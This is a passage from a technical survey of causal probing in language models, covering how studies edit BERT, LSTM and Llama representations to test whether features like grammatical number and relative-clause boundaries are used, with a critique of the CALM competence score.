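Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to correct the mistakes of an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before transformers. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and carries two vectors forward in each layer, a hidden activation and a memory cell. To choose the right verb in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", it has to carry the information that "estimate" is singular past the three words before the verb.

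Giulianelli and colleagues first trained probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's vectors, using sentences with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate at the subject, before the distracting noun appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below chance. Many errors therefore seemed to start with a poor encoding of the subject, so Giulianelli and colleagues edited the vectors at the subject.

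Once the LSTM had read the subject, they paused it and moved each vector a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe with cross-entropy loss, a step of size 0.5 works out as

h' = h + 0.5(y − p)w

Here p is the probe's probability of plural, and y is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. For the toy vector (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the INLP example, the score is 2 and p = 0.88. If the correct verb is singular, the edit changes the vector to roughly (1.74, 0.65). The score falls only to 1.56, so the probe still predicts plural, with a slightly lower probability.

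This small correction hardly affected the LSTM's other predictions. On a small corpus, Giulianelli and colleagues found no strong difference in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In the sentence about the estimate, the LSTM's scores for "issued", "in" and "2003" changed by less than 0.03. The score for the wrong verb, "suggest", fell from −5.70 to −6.44, and the score for the correct verb, "suggests", rose from −5.75 to −5.69, so the correct verb now scored higher.

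Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on a standard set of difficult agreement sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. The nonsense versions replace the words with random ones of the same grammatical type, so that meaning cannot help. The test set was small, with 41 original sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the gains amount to 3 and 18 sentences.

The edit also used the correct answer, so the gain in accuracy is unsurprising. It does show that the LSTM's later steps can use information along the direction that the probe found. Giulianelli and colleagues did not compare their edit with random ones, but a random edit would be unlikely to raise accuracy.

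### How AlterRep switches a feature

A small step along a gradient may not change the probe's answer at all. In their 2021 study of relative clauses, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced AlterRep, which puts a representation on a chosen side of the probes' boundaries wherever it starts. AlterRep uses the perpendicular directions w that INLP finds, each of length 1, and splits the representation into two parts:

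h = h_N + h_R, where h_R = Σ (w·h)w

The part h_R contains everything the INLP probes can read, and h_N is what INLP would leave after removing the feature. AlterRep keeps h_N. Along each direction it also keeps the size of the component, but gives it the sign of the chosen class and multiplies it by a strength α:

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

The toy example has only one direction, so h_R is (1.2, 1.6) and h_N is (0.8, −0.6). With α = 1, moving the vector to the negative side gives (0.8, −0.6) − (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.4, −2.2), whose score is −2. This is the mirror image of (2, 1) across the probe's boundary. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 in their main experiments, which would give (−4, −7), with a score of −8. Moving (2, 1) to the positive side, where it already lies, has no effect when α is 1, but with α = 4 the vector becomes (5.6, 5.8), with a score of 8.

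Since the directions are perpendicular, changing the component along one does not alter the score along any other. If we ignore the constant b, every INLP probe is therefore guaranteed to predict the chosen class. The guarantee covers only those probes. BERT's later layers might still recover the old value from a nonlinear encoding in h_N, so Ravfogel and colleagues advise more caution about negative results than about positive ones. The size of the edit depends on the original score. When α is 4, a vector that scores 0.1 ends up at only −0.4, so a weak encoding stays fairly weak.

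### Moving a verb into a relative clause

A relative clause is a clause that describes a noun, such as "the officers love" in this sentence:

"The skater the officers love [MASK] happy."

The missing verb is outside the relative clause, so it has to agree with "skater", while a verb inside the clause, such as "love", agrees with "officers". To follow this rule, BERT has to represent whether the masked verb is inside or outside the clause. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by switching that feature at the masked token. Switching it to "inside" should make BERT wrongly choose "are" more often, and switching it to "outside" should make this error rarer.

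The edit should have no effect if both nouns have the same number, as in "The officers that love the skaters [MASK] nice", because the verb is plural whichever noun it agrees with. It should also have no effect on sentences without a relative clause.

To find the directions, they trained INLP probes to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, some with "that" and some without it. They chose the examples so that a probe could not succeed by memorising words. For instance, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". All verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, where "liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the directions were unlikely to include information about agreement.

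AlterRep then changed eight directions in one layer at a time. For each test sentence, Ravfogel and colleagues computed an error probability, which is BERT's probability for the wrong verb form divided by its total probability for "is" and "are". Before any edit, the error probability averaged 8% in sentences where the nouns differed in number, and BERT preferred the correct form in 95% of them. The table compares the predictions with the results for the 12-layer version of BERT.

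| Test sentences | Verb encoded as | Predicted errors | Largest change in error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns differ in number | Inside the clause | More | +14 points (layer 7) |
| Nouns differ in number | Outside the clause | Fewer | −2 points (layer 6), within the margin of error |
| Nouns differ, and BERT was wrong before the edit | Outside the clause | Fewer | −16 points (layer 6) |
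| Nouns match, or no relative clause | Either | No change | No significant change |

The expected effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although probes classified words as inside or outside a relative clause with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes the boundaries of relative clauses throughout but uses them only in the middle layers. This conclusion may be too strong for the early layers, since later layers might have restored the original value after an early edit.

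Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, but the effects were smaller. BERT thus seems to encode some information that all the types share and some that is specific to each type. The 24-layer version of BERT showed a similar pattern in layers 12 to 17. In smaller versions, random edits had larger effects, but in some layers the edit that moved the verb into the clause raised errors more than random edits did. The exception was the smallest version, which has two layers and showed the expected pattern in neither.

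### Why the direction of the change matters

The 14-point rise in errors would be weak evidence on its own that BERT uses the feature. Damage unrelated to relative clauses would also push the probabilities of "is" and "are" towards 50% each, which would raise errors from 8% even if BERT didn't use it.

Damage cannot easily explain the whole pattern. Encoding the verb as outside the clause changes the same eight directions and produces a vector of the same length, but it slightly lowered errors at layer 6. However, the edit that should cause errors is also the larger one. With α = 4, a component that starts on the correct side moves by five times its original size when the edit reverses it, but by only three times when the edit strengthens it.

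The drop of 16 points needs similar care because it was measured only on sentences that BERT had got wrong. BERT's error probability on these sentences was already above 50%, so a drift towards 50% would look like an improvement. But the same drift would have raised errors in the other 95% of sentences, and at layer 6 the overall error rate did not rise. Edits of this kind made BERT prefer the correct verb in up to 30% of the sentences it had got wrong.

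The other controls are also evidence against general damage. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten sets of random directions, error rates changed slightly in some cases, but the pattern matched none of their predictions. The sentences with matching nouns are a less strict control, since both nouns require the same verb form, which BERT might choose even from a damaged representation. Stronger edits also raised error rates in sentences without a relative clause, at α = 8 and to a lesser degree at α = 6, perhaps because the edited vectors were unlike any that BERT normally produces.

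A removal experiment is a weaker test than the relative-clause experiment. It predicts only that accuracy will drop more than it does after random edits, which would also happen if the probe's directions carried other useful information. In the relative-clause experiment, edits along such directions would have had to raise errors with one sign, lower them with the other, and leave sentences without a conflict unaffected.

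### Where BERT uses the subject's number

Relative clauses help determine which noun the verb agrees with, but BERT also needs that noun's number to choose the verb form. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) investigated where BERT uses this information. They also used INLP to remove it, but from only one token at a time, either the subject noun or the masked verb, and then tested BERT on agreement in sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost after each removal. Layer 0 is the word vectors before the first layer.

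| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number removed from the noun | 32 | 32 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number removed from the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where the drop was 6 points for the noun and 3 for the masked verb. In the other layers, the drops from removing the directions that INLP found are therefore almost entirely specific to those directions. Up to layer 8, BERT's choice depends on the number encoded at the noun, and from layer 9 on it depends on the number encoded at the masked verb. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the information moves from the noun to the masked verb before layer 9.

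Probes can read the subject's number from both tokens at layer 8, but removing it from the noun lowered the score by only 4 points, and removing it from the masked verb did not lower it at all. BERT clearly still needs the number at this depth. When it is removed from one token, the other token or another word in the sentence can probably supply it. Testing only the masked verb at layer 8 might therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that BERT does not use number at that layer.

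BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues trained INLP on nouns, on visible verbs and on masked verbs, then removed each set of directions from the other kind of word. Removing the verb directions from the subject noun did not hurt accuracy, and removing the noun directions from the masked verb had little effect. These results also serve as a control, because they show that removing directions that encode number for another kind of word does little harm.

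They also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together, and it could read number almost perfectly from both, including masked verbs. Removing the directions INLP found with this mixed training set affected agreement at the noun but had little effect at the masked verb. At the masked verb, the probe evidently separated singular from plural using an encoding that BERT's later layers do not depend on. A probe can therefore read a feature accurately, and the model can use that feature, without the probe having found the encoding the model uses.

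Lasri and colleagues traced how number information moves between tokens by blocking attention, the only route between them. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points, and layers 6 to 10 accounted for nearly all of this drop. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest effect from layers 2 to 8. Most of the information seems to reach the verb indirectly, through other tokens that attend to the subject. However, blocking all attention to the subject hides everything about it, not just its number, so the loss of other information may explain part of the larger drop.

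### The distracting noun

These studies give good evidence that BERT relies on two task-causal features, the number of the subject and the boundary of the relative clause. But none of them edited the number of a distracting noun, so they cannot show whether BERT relies on that too. A model that gave some weight to every noun before the verb, and the most to the subject, could lose a similar amount of accuracy when an edit removed the subject's number.

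The relative-clause experiment comes closest to testing this. When AlterRep edited BERT's representations to encode the verb as inside the clause, BERT more often chose a verb that agreed with the noun there, as grammar requires. The number of that noun must therefore be available to BERT. The experiment doesn't show whether the noun also influences BERT's choice in an unedited sentence, where it should have no influence.

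In Wikipedia sentences, a distracting noun often has the same number as the subject, so INLP may have removed traces of both nouns' number at the masked verb. The 33-point drop at layer 11 shows that BERT uses number there, but not which noun the number came from.

A direct test would use the noun directions from Lasri and colleagues to remove the distracting noun's number. If BERT relies only on the subject, accuracy should stay the same. If the distracting noun causes errors, accuracy should improve in sentences where the two nouns differ in number. Damage to the model's representations would be a much less plausible explanation for an improvement than for a drop in accuracy. Canby and colleagues later edited the encoded numbers of the two nouns separately, but only at the masked verb.

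### Number in larger models

Experiments on larger models have since reversed agreement far more completely. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). In each model, a single direction at the last token of the prompt controlled the choice between singular and plural verbs. To reverse that choice, Schiffman reflected the representation across the plane perpendicular to the direction. This is the same as AlterRep with one direction and α = 1, except that Schiffman measures from the average representation instead of zero.

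Schiffman uses AUROC to measure how well each model's preference for plural verbs separates plural prompts from singular ones. The edit lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09 in Llama-3.1 and from 0.89 to 0.08 in Qwen2.5. General damage would bring it to about 0.5, so scores this far below 0.5 are strong evidence that the edit switched the subject's number. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, one model's probability for "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01, and its probability for "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman applied the edit throughout longer texts, the models also made mistakes with other verbs, such as "have" for "has".

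However, Schiffman derived these directions partly from gradients of the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", not from a probe of the subject. The edits were also made near the end of the network, at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1 and layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5. They show how the models represent the verb form they are about to produce, but give little evidence about which noun determined it. The same objection applies to the method in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, which uses no probe and pushes the representation directly towards the other verb. In the last layer, its direction is the difference between the model's output vectors for the two verb forms, so a large enough step must change the model's preference whatever the subject is.

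One of Schiffman's results may still reflect the influence of the distracting noun. Removing the direction, instead of reversing it, should produce a score near 0.5, the level of chance, but the scores were between 0.10 and 0.24. Every prompt in this test contained a distracting noun whose number was the opposite of the subject's, so the models may have relied on that noun once the main signal was gone. Schiffman did not test this by editing the noun itself.

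Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did edit the subject, using latents (directions learned without labels) in Pythia-70M. Removing plural latents from a plural subject made Pythia produce singular verbs, while singular latents had a weaker effect. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The difference suggests that Pythia represents singular largely as the absence of plural. If so, removing a subject's number and switching it to singular may be nearly the same edit.

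## Fourteen word-relation tasks in BERT and RoBERTa

Davies and colleagues edited both task-causal and spurious features in 14 tasks about word meanings, whereas the agreement experiments on BERT targeted only task-causal features. They call their framework CALM (Competence-based Analysis of Language Models) and summarize the results in a single competence score.

### One task-causal relation and thirteen spurious ones

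The tasks come from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences that test what language models know. Each task covers one relation from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. In IsA, which has about 2,000 sentences, the model has to name a category, as in "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light", where the answer is "device". Other tasks cover parts and wholes (PartOf, HasA), materials (MadeOf), places (AtLocation), abilities (CapableOf) and purposes (UsedFor). The rest include relations involving events and motives, such as HasPrerequisite and CausesDesire.

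In each task, Davies and colleagues treat the relation the task asks about as task-causal and the other 13 as spurious. If a model completes the laser sentence using the category relation, its answer should change when an edit switches that relation off and stay the same when an edit targets PartOf or MadeOf. If edits to the other relations also change the answer, the model is presumably relying on general associations between words.

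They tested standard BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million parameters), a variant with an improved training procedure. For each relation, they trained a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers of 768 units. Its input joins two final-layer vectors end to end, the vector of the [MASK] token and the vector of a candidate word when that word fills the blank. The label is 1, meaning that the relation holds, if the candidate is the correct word, such as "device", and 0 if it is a wrong word taken from the answers to other sentences in the same task.

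Davies and colleagues edited only the [MASK] vector in the final layer. The model predicts the masked word from that vector alone, and no later layer can restore what the edit changes.

### Editing a representation by attacking the probe

INLP and AlterRep require linear probes. Davies and colleagues wanted a method that works with any probe that has a gradient, including nonlinear ones, and found it in research on fooling image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a classifier can fail when every pixel of an image changes by a tiny but carefully chosen amount. They computed such changes with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Davies and colleagues apply it to a representation h and call the result a gradient-based intervention:

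h' = h − ε · sign(∇ loss(h, z'))

Here z' is the value that the edit should encode, and the loss is the probe's error when z' is the target. The gradient ∇ states, for each number in h, how the loss would respond to a small increase. FGSM keeps only its sign, so every number moves by exactly ε in the direction that lowers the loss. (Davies and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula, but the step they describe lowers the loss, which requires a minus.)

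Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, PGD returns it to that limit. PGD can follow a curved boundary that a single FGSM step might miss. Davies and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps of size ε/10, but their main results come from FGSM.

The target value z' is always 0, which here is the probe's label for "the relation does not hold". The edit is therefore a counterfactual intervention that changes the relation's value to 0, and the probe was trained on examples with that value.

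The linear probe w = (0.6, 0.8) gives the toy vector (2, 1) a score of 2. Both entries of w are positive, so FGSM with bound ε lowers the score by subtracting ε from both numbers in the vector. The score falls by ε(0.6 + 0.8) = 1.4ε, so it crosses the boundary at 0 only if ε exceeds 2/1.4, or about 1.43. Davies and colleagues used ε = 0.1, which would change the toy vector to (1.9, 0.9) and lower its score only to 1.86.

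In 768 dimensions, the same limit on each number allows a much larger change in the score, because many small changes add up. The step has length 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8, compared with 0.14 in two dimensions. As Goodfellow and colleagues explain, a linear probe's score changes by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If w has length 1 and its entries follow a normal distribution, that sum is about 22, so the score falls by about 2.2, which takes a score of 2 below zero. A random step of the same length, which moves each number up or down by 0.1, typically changes the score by only 0.1, because most of the changes cancel.

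An attack this efficient can change the probe's answer without making the representation resemble one with the other value. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, although the pattern it added did not look to a human observer as if it were related to the difference between a 3 and a 7. In a language model, such a change might not affect the later computation, or might affect it through some part that is unrelated to the targeted feature. In the 768-dimensional example, the step has a component of about 2.2 along the probe's direction and one of about 1.7 perpendicular to it, which has no effect on this probe's output.

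The size of ε is a compromise. Davies and colleagues report that even random changes did considerable damage at ε = 0.3, while bounds below 0.1 altered predictions for only a few test sentences. Damage is also a concern around 0.1, since Canby and colleagues later measured a completeness of 0.89 but a selectivity of only 0.40 for FGSM in BERT's last layer with ε = 0.112.

The CALM probes take 1,536 numbers as input, 768 from the [MASK] token and 768 from the candidate word. FGSM changes all of them, but only the [MASK] half goes back into the model. If the changes to the candidate word's half account for much of the shift in the probe's output, the model receives only part of the edit that caused the shift.

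### The competence score

Each test sentence undergoes 14 edits, one for each relation. After each edit, Davies and colleagues compare the model's k most probable words with its k most probable words before the edit. Let r be the share of the original words that survive. A fully competent model should keep none of them after the task-causal edit and all of them after each spurious edit. The competence score is therefore

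C = [(1 − r_c) + r_1 + r_2 + … + r_13] / 14

where r_c is the share that survives the task-causal edit and r_1 to r_13 are the shares that survive the spurious ones. Suppose that k is 5 and two of the original five words remain after an edit. Then r is 0.4, and the edit adds 0.6 to the sum if it is the task-causal one and 0.4 if it is spurious. Davies and colleagues average the score over the test sentences, over all values of k from 1 to 10, and over ten runs with newly initialised probes.

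This score compares a model with its own unedited predictions, not with the correct answers. Accuracy is the share of sentences whose correct answer is among the k most probable words, also averaged over k from 1 to 10. For both measures, the candidates are limited to words that are the correct answer to at least one sentence in the task.

BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate, at 0.3099 and 0.3094, but BERT had the higher competence score, 0.381 against 0.334. BERT's competence score was higher on 12 of the 14 tasks. RoBERTa's was higher on the other two, where it was also substantially more accurate. Across the 14 tasks, the competence gap between the models tended to be larger where the accuracy gap was larger. The rank correlation was 0.508, with a p-value of 0.064, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

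For comparison, a model whose answers changed completely after every edit would score 1/14, or 0.071. BERT and RoBERTa score well above this on every task, so Davies and colleagues conclude that both are much more competent than a model that does not distinguish task-causal from spurious features. They also see signs of reliance on spurious associations, which might explain why earlier studies found that BERT's answers to category questions change when the question is reworded or a singular noun is made plural.

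### What a score of 0.381 can mean

A model whose answers change after every edit is only one example of a model that makes no distinction. A model whose answers never change makes none either, and the formula gives it 13/14, or 0.929, a far better score than BERT's. More generally, a model that keeps a share q of its answers after every edit, whichever relation the edit targets, scores

(1 − q + 13q) / 14 = (1 + 12q) / 14

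This equals BERT's 0.381 when q = 0.36 and RoBERTa's 0.334 when q = 0.31. Davies and colleagues do not discuss these cases, which undermine the comparison with the 1/14 baseline. A score above 1/14 does not show that a model treats the task-causal relation differently from the others.

The table applies the formula to seven imaginary models. The last three behave very differently but all have BERT's score.

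| Behaviour of the model | Share kept after the task-causal edit | Average share kept after spurious edits | Competence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies only on the task-causal relation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relies only on the spurious relations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes every answer after every edit | 0 | 0 | 0.071 |
| Never changes an answer | 1 | 1 | 0.929 |
| Reacts in the same way to every edit | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.381 |
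| Loses every answer after the task-causal edit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.381 |
| Ignores the task-causal edit | 1 | 0.41 | 0.381 |

BERT's score of 0.381 is possible only if it kept, on average, between 33% and 41% of its top words after the spurious edits, whatever the task-causal edit did. For RoBERTa the range is 28% to 36%. Edits to relations that should be irrelevant therefore replaced roughly 60 to 70% of each model's top words. If those edits changed only the relations they targeted, this would be strong evidence that both models depend heavily on spurious relations.

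There is good reason to doubt that the edits were clean. In the causal model behind CALM, PartOf is already absent for the sentence about the laser, so switching it off should change nothing. But FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still moves nearly every number in the representation by 0.1, even if the probe already predicts with high confidence that the relation is absent. The spurious edits are therefore about as large as the task-causal one. This makes the two kinds easier to compare, but 13 of the 14 edits change a representation that an ideal edit would leave alone.

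The score also depends on the bound ε. If ε were close to zero, hardly any answer would change, and every model would score close to 0.929. Davies and colleagues found that smaller bounds altered only a few predictions, so BERT and RoBERTa could presumably both have scored much higher with weaker edits, even while relying on the same features.

To judge spurious reliance, one would need at least the two kinds of result separately, the share of answers that change after the task-causal edit and the average share that change after the spurious edits. A third figure, the share that change after random edits with the same bound, would give some idea of how much general fragility contributes. If BERT lost 90% of its answers after task-causal edits, 60% after spurious ones and 5% after random ones, it would be reasonable to say that it prefers the task-causal relation but uses the others too. If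 the first two figures were equal, the experiment would give no evidence of a preference. One could also average the two kinds of edit with equal weight:

[(1 − r_c) + average of r_1 to r_13] / 2

This version gives 0.5 to every model that treats all the relations alike, whether its answers are stable or not.

The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa has the same weakness. RoBERTa would score lower if its answers were merely less stable when every number in the final vector shifts by 0.1, and that shift may be larger relative to one model's typical values than to the other's. Stability could also explain the correlation with accuracy. A model that is more confident on a task will often be more accurate, and its answers will also change less under any edit, which improves 13 of the 14 terms in the score.

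### What the 14 probes may have read

Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the relations are not independent. For instance, knowing that a tree is made of bark helps in judging whether it is a plant. A competent model could use such a connection, and doing so would lower its score. They argue that 13 varied relations, taken together, may still be a fair proxy for spurious associations between words.

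The probes' training data raise a more serious doubt. To train the IsA probe, Davies and colleagues paired each sentence with its correct answer and with the answer to another IsA sentence. The probe could learn to reject "mammal" as a completion of the laser sentence because mammals have nothing to do with lasers. It never had to reject a word that fits the sentence but is related to "laser" in some other way. BERT also computes its prediction directly from the final-layer [MASK] vector, so this vector must contain a lot of information about the word BERT predicts. A probe could do well by checking whether the candidate is that word.

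If so, the 14 probes learned much the same feature, whether a word suits the blank, rather than 14 different relations. An attack on any of them would then tend to push BERT away from its answer, and spurious edits would change as many predictions as task-causal ones. One could test this by giving the PartOf probe correct pairs from the IsA task. If the probe accepted them, it would not be detecting the part-whole relation.

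Editing only the last layer makes this problem worse. It rules out recovery, but by that point BERT has nearly finished computing its word prediction, and the information it used may no longer be encoded separately at the masked token. In Lasri and colleagues' agreement experiments, for example, editing only the last layer would have missed the role of the subject noun, whose encoded number mattered only in earlier layers.

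Davies and colleagues present the 14 tasks as a first test of their framework on small models that researchers understand fairly well. They chose models just complex enough for the tasks, and say that the method can scale to much larger ones. They also concede that an edit may be meant to produce a combination of feature values that no real input has.

### Switching the parse of an ambiguous sentence

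Sentences with two valid readings avoid the problem of impossible combinations. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used them in an earlier experiment that also followed a probe's gradient. One of their sentences is:

"The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling."

The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. The two readings have different parse trees, which are diagrams of how the words in a sentence depend on one another. Tucker and colleagues trained probes on BERT's representations, including a distance probe that predicts how many links separate two words in the tree and a depth probe that predicts how far each word is from the top.

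They chose one of the two parses and repeatedly adjusted the sentence's representation to bring the probe's output closer to that parse. They call the result a counterfactual embedding. Unlike CALM, the procedure sets no limit on how far the representation may move. It stops only when the probe's loss has not improved for 5,000 updates in a row. The optimiser they used moves each number in the representation by about 0.0001 per update, so a thousand updates in the same direction would cover the distance that CALM allows. Davies and colleagues criticise the lack of a limit because it may cause indiscriminate damage.

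As in the relative-clause experiment, the two edits should have opposite effects, which partly guards against that objection. Editing toward the plural parse should make "were" more likely, and editing toward the singular parse should make "was" more likely.

Tucker and colleagues used a nonlinear distance probe to edit a 24-layer BERT. As predicted, edits toward the plural parse gave plural words a higher probability than edits toward the singular parse did, for any edited layer from 4 to 21. Edits to layers 5 to 19 had a similar effect on sentences such as "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", where one parse calls for an adverb like "immediately" and the other for a noun or pronoun like "she". Edits guided by a depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe was also accurate.

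Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment on a BERT further trained to answer questions about a passage. For example, given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", the model had to identify who was desperate. The answer depends on whether "who were desperate" describes both groups or only the men. None of the probes changed the answers consistently, and the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of parse. They took this as a sign that the question-answering model might not use the syntax their probes detected, but acknowledged that they could not prove it.

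### Redundant copies of a feature

An edit can also fail because the model stores the same information twice. Suppose two coordinates of a representation both encode whether the subject is singular or plural, so that plural subjects have (1, 1) and singular ones have (−1, −1). A probe with weights (0, 1) reads the feature perfectly from the second coordinate alone. If the model's later layers use only the first coordinate, an edit that changes (1, 1) to (1, −1) flips the probe's answer but has no effect on the model's output. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model does not use the feature. INLP is less prone to this error because each new probe in its loop is trained to find information that the previous ones missed.

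Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They estimated how much information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), a word's fourth-layer representation contains about the word's depth in the parse tree, then did the same for each half of the representation.

| Model | First 384 numbers | Last 384 numbers | All 768 numbers |
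|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| BERT trained on question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| BERT trained on inference between sentences | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Either half of the question-answering model's representation contains nearly as much information about depth as the whole. If the information in the two halves did not overlap, the whole would contain about 5.5 nats. These figures are estimates of a lower bound, so the true total may be higher, but it would have to be nearly twice as high to eliminate the overlap.

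To solve this, Tucker and colleagues added dropout to the probe's input. During training, dropout sets a random share of the numbers to zero, with a new random set for each batch. A probe that depends on a single copy of the feature fails whenever that copy is missing, so training favours probes that use all the copies. In the example with two numbers, the weights might become (0.5, 0.5), and an edit that follows the gradient would then change both. They turned dropout off when they used the probe to edit.

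With 40% dropout, even depth probes changed which verb BERT preferred. The question-answering model, which had seemed in 2021 not to use syntax, now shifted its answers toward the chosen parse. The effect was clearest for sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" and smaller for two other kinds of ambiguity. Summarized across layers, the effects for depth probes were larger at every positive dropout rate than without dropout. Better probe accuracy cannot explain this, since dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting parse trees.

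Dropout probably does not explain all of the difference from the 2021 result. The new experiment used a 12-layer BERT, while the earlier one used a 24-layer model. Even a distance probe without dropout had a small effect on the 12-layer model, and that effect shrank when Tucker and colleagues trained the probe for 30 rounds, as in 2021, instead of 100. Edits guided by dropout probes may also be larger, because they have to change more numbers before the probe's loss falls to the same level. But a larger edit alone would not explain why the answers moved towards whichever parse the edit encoded.

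Tucker and colleagues also wrote 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", where "was" indicates that the cabinet is green. They used distance probes to insert the correct parse at layer 4, and the question-answering model's answers improved, a result that is harder to attribute to damage. Probes with more dropout usually helped more, although those with the most dropout became less helpful with the largest edits. As with the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues corrected, the edit supplied part of the solution, so the improvement does not show how much the unedited model depends on parse information.

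The method found no effect in two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. No edit shifted their predictions by more than one percentage point on a set of ambiguous sentences. Dropout makes redundancy a less likely explanation, but others remain. For example, both models gave the same answer to every sentence in the set, and a model that strongly favours one answer may need a much larger edit before its output changes.

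### Gradient edits and probe directions in larger models

A probe can miss the encoding that a model uses even when the model holds only one copy of the feature. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied this in Llama-2-7B, which is about 60 times the size of BERT. They prompted it with a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and looked at which digit it predicted for the decade. Earlier research had found a direction that influences the model's answers to questions about birth years, so if an edit along a probe's direction failed, the failure was due to the probe.

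They compared an ordinary linear regression with ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. If one describes the representations by directions that do not correlate with one another, the weight of each direction has a simple formula:

weight = covariance with the birth year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so it can give a large weight to a direction along which the representations hardly vary. Take a direction with a variance of 0.0001 that has a covariance of 0.0001 with the birth year purely by chance. Its weight is 1, twice that of a genuinely informative direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. With the values that worked best for Llama, λ = 10,000 and n = 8,000, the two weights become 0.00008 and 0.22.

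Emneby and colleagues tested each probe's direction by taking the representations of two people and replacing the first person's component along that direction with the second person's. The model's prediction should then move towards the second person's decade. The table shows the squared errors for the probes' directions and, for comparison, a third direction that they trained directly to have the right effect on the output.

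| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the predicted decade after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the effect of edits | 0.689 | 6.4 |

Editing with the probe that read the birth year best gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no edit. Part of the probe's reading accuracy must be due to overfitting, because Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples and measured the reading error on those same examples. But overfitting is not the whole explanation. In a small transformer for which they could list every possible input up to a certain length, a probe fitted by ordinary regression again read the target feature accurately but failed to change the output as intended.

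They recommend choosing λ by how well the edits work. This makes sense when researchers know that the model uses the feature and want to find where. It is a less neutral way to test whether the model uses the feature at all, because it selects the probe that gives the most positive result. Testing the chosen probe on new examples would reduce this problem.

FGSM and PGD have also had mixed success in larger models. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* applied both to probes of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final layer. On agreement sentences from Wikipedia, FGSM had a completeness of 0.58 and a selectivity of 0.33. On artificial agreement sentences with a distracting phrase, it scored 1.00 and 0.83, while PGD scored below 0.37 on both measures. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, PGD was more reliable than FGSM on the same artificial sentences. The results evidently depend heavily on the model, the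 data and the probe. Some of the Pythia probes were initially only about 70% accurate.

One study of Llama edited birth year, and the other edited grammatical features such as the subject's number. Both edited only features that determine the right answer, so neither repeated CALM's comparison between task-causal and spurious features in a larger model.

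## Testing for shortcuts in inference, diagnosis and physics questions

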